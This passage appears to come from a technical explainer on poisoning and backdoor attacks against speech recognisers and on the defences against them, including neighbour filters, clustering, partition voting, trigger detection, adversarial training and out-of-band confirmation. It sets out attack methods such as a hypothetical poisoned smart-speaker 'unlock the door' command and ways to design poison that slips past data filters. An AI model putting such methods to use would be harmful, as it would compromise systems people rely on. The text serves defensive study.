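*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*) = *f*(*x*; *θ*) for every allowed perturbation *δ*

To resist poisoning, the developer's whole training process has to satisfy

*f*(*x*; *θ*(*D*′)) = *f*(*x*; *θ*(*D*)) for every allowed training set *D*′

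where *θ*(*D*) stands for the parameters that come from training on the data *D*. In the evasion condition, "allowed" usually means a limit on loudness. In the poisoning condition, it means a limit on how many recordings the attacker can add or alter, and perhaps on how much each one changes. The sound *x* is the same on both sides of the poisoning condition, so a defence that examines *x* has nothing to find.

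Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, write targeted poisoning as one minimisation inside another. In the notation used here, the attacker wants the output *y* for the recording *x* and has to

minimise ℓ(*x*, *y*; *θ*(*D*′)) over *D*′, where *θ*(*D*′) minimises the total loss on *D*′

An evasion attacker only has to minimise ℓ(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) over *δ*, with *θ* fixed. A poisoning attacker who changes one training recording must train a new model to see the exact effect. VenoMave approximates this by training new surrogates in every round.

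To test a finished model against evasion, defenders can take any recording and search for a perturbation that causes an error. To test for poisoning in the same way, they would have to train a model on every candidate data set, without knowing which recording the attacker is targeting. Geiping and colleagues point out that a defender can measure a general loss of accuracy, but has no real way to detect an attack that affects only a few chosen inputs.

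A backdoor attack triggered by an added sound *t* changes both the input and the training data, so the model's output is *f*(*x* + *t*; *θ*(*D*′)). The defender can stop it by removing the trigger from the input or by keeping the poison out of the training data.

### "Unlock the door", by two routes

Suppose a smart speaker controls the lock on somebody's front door. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a song until the recogniser transcribes it as "unlock the door", then gets the household to play it. The harmful material is in the sound, which the speaker's manufacturer could examine as it arrives, or afterwards if the device kept a recording. The attack doesn't change the model, so the danger ends when the song stops, though the attacker can make another.

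In the poisoning attack, the attacker alters several hundred recordings of the word "unlock" in a public collection, and the manufacturer trains its recogniser on them. Months later, the attacker plays an unaltered recording of somebody saying "lock the door". People in the house hear "lock the door", but the recogniser returns "unlock the door". This attack goes further than VenoMave, which replaced digits and single command words. The evidence is in the training data, so only somebody with access to that data can look for it. Deleting the altered recordings afterwards doesn't repair the model. The manufacturer would have to retrain it and send the new version to every device.

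A third attacker might poison the training data so that the model transcribes any sentence followed by a chime as "unlock the door". The table shows what the same defences could do in each case.

| Defence | Altered song | Poisoned data, ordinary recording | Poisoned data, added chime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformation | Can expose the perturbation or force it to be louder | Has no added sound to remove | Can detect or remove some triggers |
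| Adversarial training | Helps against perturbations like those in training | Has to simulate poisoning instead | Can make the backdoor weaker or stronger |
| Data filtering | No effect | Can remove poison that differs from clean data | Worked on mislabelled single words |
| Clean retraining | The attacker makes a new song | Removes the cause if the new data are clean | Often works, but some backdoors survive |
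| Control of data sources | No effect | Makes poison harder to plant | Makes poison harder to plant |
| Confirmation of sensitive actions | Stops the unlocking if the attacker cannot confirm | Same | Same |

Developers can control data sources partly by limiting how much any one contributor can supply. VenoMave needed to alter about one recording in 22, which would be difficult for somebody allowed to contribute only one in a thousand. A developer who keeps track of who supplied each file could also retrain without a suspicious contributor's recordings. Neither measure helps if the attacker controls the training itself, as in the speaker-activated attack.

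### Comparing training examples with their neighbours

A poisoned training example often has a different label from the examples most similar to it. Deep k-NN, a defence for image classifiers, uses a network to turn each training example into a list of features, finds the *k* examples with the most similar features, and removes the example if its label differs from the most common label among them. With a well-chosen *k*, it found virtually all the poison from two attacks, according to *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019).

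The choice of *k* matters because poisoned frames can be each other's neighbours. Suppose 50 poisoned frames labelled "unlock" surround one frame of someone saying "lock". If *k* is 20, a poisoned frame's neighbours may all be poisoned too, so its label looks normal. If *k* is 120, at most 49 of its neighbours are poisoned, and if the other 71 are mostly "lock" frames, the defence removes the poisoned frame.

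*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) describes an image attack that surrounds its target in much the same way as VenoMave. It reports that the Deep k-NN defence found all the poison once *k* was about twice the number of poisoned images. However, the defender doesn't know that number, and a large *k* also removes clean images. Stopping the attack completely meant discarding more than 70 images, 45 of them clean. The defence is also likely to fail if the poisoned images outnumber the clean images of the target's true class.

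VenoMave's main attack would not have that last advantage. For each original state, it used poisoned frames equal in number to 0.5% of that state's frames in the training data, so the clean frames far outnumbered the poisoned ones. A neighbour test might therefore find the poison, but Aghakhani and colleagues discuss such tests and don't report trying one. They also note that the defender may not have the data, as in federated learning, where many devices train on their own recordings and don't share them with the developer.

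One filter has worked well on speech, though only on single words. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests it against a backdoor triggered by a quiet clap. The attacker added the clap to 10% of the recordings in a large class of miscellaneous words and relabelled them "left". Without a defence, the model classified miscellaneous words containing the clap as "left" 99.75% of the time.

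The filter first trains a network on the recordings without their labels, since the attacker may have changed those. It sorts the recordings into 1,000 groups by similarity and keeps only those with the most common label in their group. A second round of grouping uses features that separate the remaining labels more clearly. The filter removed 99.7% of the poison and 5.5% of the clean recordings, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.25%, the same as with a perfect filter. When the attacker's chosen word was "on" instead of "left", the backdoor still worked 7.6% of the time.

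Two filters developed for images failed in the same test. Activation clustering, which groups examples by their effect on the last layer of the poisoned model, removed only 4% of the poisoned recordings. Spectral signatures, which looks for an unusual direction of variation in the features, removed 70%, but about 1,600 remained and the backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time.

The successful filter depends on a mismatch between a recording's sound and its label. VenoMave's poison mostly sounds like its label, so this filter might keep it. Full sentences would also be harder to sort because few recordings share a transcript, so a group would have no common label.

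### Poison designed to pass the filter

Attackers who know how a data filter works can design around it, just as they can with detectors of altered audio. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes that common filters assume poisoned data lies far from clean data.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested this on text classifiers. They considered five filters, which removed examples that

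- were far from the average of their class
- were far from that average along the line between the two classes
- fitted poorly under a model trained on all the data
- varied in directions that most of the data did not
- were far from their fifth-nearest neighbour

An attacker can easily defeat the last of these by putting six poisoned examples in the same place. Each then has five neighbours at distance zero, so all six look normal even when they are far from everything else. Averages are harder to shift with a few examples. For filters based on averages, Koh and colleagues added the filter's limit to the attack's optimisation, so that it searched only for poison that would pass.

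Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, despite defences that filter training data. Those defences stopped the older attacks tested, which were not designed to evade them.

The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Few real attackers would know all of this. The models were also simple linear classifiers, and the attacker aimed to cause errors in general rather than one chosen mistake. Designing poison for a speech recogniser is harder because each attempt requires more training.

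### Pruning a finished model

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to repair the model. Pruning removes the parts of the network that are inactive on clean examples, on the theory that they respond only to the trigger. The developer then usually trains the pruned model on clean data to recover its accuracy.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tried this combination against seven backdoors in a classifier of small images. It completely removed one, but the other six still worked between 71% and 99.9% of the time. The backdoors' average success rate fell only from 97% to 79%. According to Geiping and colleagues, an attacker can also make poison that activates the same parts of the network as clean data, so there is no idle part to remove.

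These tests of pruning were on images. The evidence for speech comes from ordinary retraining with clean audio.

### A guarantee from separate models

Levine and Feizi's method limits the damage any one recording can do by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each and taking a majority vote. Geiping and colleagues mention it among the robust training methods.

Suppose the assignment of a recording to a part depends only on that recording. An added recording then affects one model and can change at most one vote. If that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. The result is therefore safe from *r* added recordings as long as

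*n*₁ − *n*₂ > 2*r*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of votes for the two answers. If 80 of 100 models return "lock the door" and 15 return "unlock the door", the gap is 65 and the answer survives any 32 added recordings. It doesn't matter what they contain or how cleverly the attacker made them.

The guarantee is hard to achieve against an attack as large as VenoMave, which poisoned about 388 recordings. The gap would have to exceed 776 votes, so the developer would need at least 777 models. The digit collection in that study had 8,623 training recordings, which would leave each model with about 11. Larger collections would help only if the attacker's share of them stayed small. Running hundreds of recognisers on every command would also be slow.

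Voting on whole sentences is difficult, as it is in randomised smoothing, because full transcripts rarely match exactly. Voting would be more practical for a short list of commands than for free speech.

Smoothing and partitioning therefore give different guarantees, and neither implies the other. Smoothing protects against an attacker who adds a limited amount of sound to a recording the system is transcribing, while partitioning protects against one who adds a limited number of recordings to the training data.

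### Triggers that a device can catch at the input

Backdoors with an added trigger are an exception to the rule that poisoning needs training-side defences. The trigger has to reach the microphone, so the device can check incoming audio for it.

Xin and Lv do this in two steps. *SpeechGuard* first makes several copies of a recording and mixes a different strong disturbance into each. On an ordinary recording, the disturbances make the classifier uncertain. On one with a trigger, the classifier tends to keep returning the attacker's word with confidence, because the backdoor depends on the trigger and not on the speech. The detector measures the classifier's average uncertainty over *N* copies:

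*H* = (1/*N*) Σ_n ( −Σ_i *p*_{n,i} log₂ *p*_{n,i} )

Here *p*_{n,i} is the probability that the classifier gives to word *i* for copy *n*. A copy adds 0 to the sum if the classifier gives one word a probability of 1, and 2 if it divides the probability evenly among four words. The detector flags a recording when *H* is unusually low.

WaveGuard and *SpeechGuard* both disturb a recording and check how the output changes. WaveGuard flags the recording if a small disturbance changes the transcript too much, while *SpeechGuard* flags it if a large disturbance changes the answer too little. A company that wanted to catch both attacks at the input would need both tests.

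In the second step, a small network estimates which frequencies at each moment belong to the trigger and removes them, so that the classifier can still recognise the speech. This works best when the trigger and the speech occupy different frequencies, but an attacker could choose a trigger that overlaps with speech, such as a spoken word. Xin and Lv train the network using masks calculated from the clean speech and the trigger separately. A defender who has only the poisoned recording would not have these masks.

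### What adversarial training does to backdoors

Adversarial training can protect a model from evasion but also make it easier to poison. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu put a small sticker on 5% of the training images, all from the class the attacker wanted the model to predict, and left their labels unchanged. They then trained one model normally and another on adversarial examples.

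| Image collection | Backdoor success, normal training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects) | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore faint, fragile patterns and rely on clear ones. A sticker that always appears with the same label is a clear pattern, so the model learns it. A meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published the paper, suggested that the finding might be better described as this difference in features than as a trade-off between two kinds of robustness.

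Weng and colleagues also report that two data filters worked less well on adversarially trained models, while a method that finds and unlearns triggers after training worked better. But they compared mislabelled poisoned data under normal training with correctly labelled poisoned data under adversarial training. The labels may therefore explain part of the difference, especially for the filters.

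*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lists several later studies that also observed that robustness to some adversarial attacks can increase vulnerability to backdoors. Gao and colleagues found that the effect depends on the perturbations used in training. On CIFAR-10, when training changed each pixel by up to 12 of its 255 brightness levels, a small patch still triggered the backdoor every time. At 16 levels the backdoor almost disappeared, but the model's accuracy fell to about 70%. Training on images with slightly shifted pixels also removed the backdoor and kept accuracy at about 85%, but it didn't work well against a trigger blended into the whole image.

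Adversarial training that combined both kinds of perturbation reduced the average success rate of seven backdoors from 97% to 2.4%, but accuracy also fell from 94% to 82%. In audio, a short chime may resemble the patch, and a continuous tone may resemble the blended image. It has not been tested whether adversarial training affects these audio triggers in the same way.

Geiping and colleagues changed the method so that the model practises against poisoning. For each small batch of training data, their program does the following:

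1. It randomly divides the examples into pretend poison and pretend targets.
2. It alters the poison with a known attack, so that training on it would make the model misclassify the targets.
3. It trains the model on both groups with their correct labels.

Against one of the strongest attacks on models trained from scratch, this defence reduced the success rate from 90% to zero in 20 trials, though the true rate could be as high as 14%. The attackers knew about the defence and trained their surrogate in the same way. When the victim retrained only the last layer, the defence reduced the success rate of *Bullseye Polytope* from 100% to 10%, and the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. Ordinary adversarial training reduced that attack's success rate to 5%, but accuracy fell to 78%.

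The defence took about 40 minutes instead of eight in that comparison. The extra time could be a serious obstacle for speech, where even ordinary adversarial training is slow. The developer must also decide in advance how large a change to prepare for, and VenoMave's changes had more than half the power of the speech in the frames it altered.

Some poisoned data contains no perturbation. In *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication* (Li, Baird and Lin, 2022), the attacker submits ordinary recordings of their own voice under the victim's name, so that the system accepts both people. Adversarial training doesn't apply, because the recordings are normal and only the name is wrong. Existing defences distinguished attacked accounts from normal ones with about 60% accuracy, while a classifier built for this attack reached about 95%. That classifier protects voice authentication and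 would not detect a false transcript.

### Confirmation that bypasses the recogniser

If the smart speaker asks before it opens the door, it makes no difference whether a perturbation or a backdoor produced the command.

The answer should not pass through the same recogniser. The attacker could play a "yes", or a speaker-activated backdoor could make the model transcribe its target's "no" as "yes". A button on the owner's phone or a code typed on the lock avoids both problems, unless the attacker also has the phone or the code.

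The confirmation request also has to specify the action. In the bank-transfer experiment, the compromised recogniser added a payment to whatever the target had said. A question such as "Shall I go ahead?" would sound like a reply to the target's real request, so they would probably agree. A message on the phone showing the $5,000 payment and its recipient would give them a reason to refuse.
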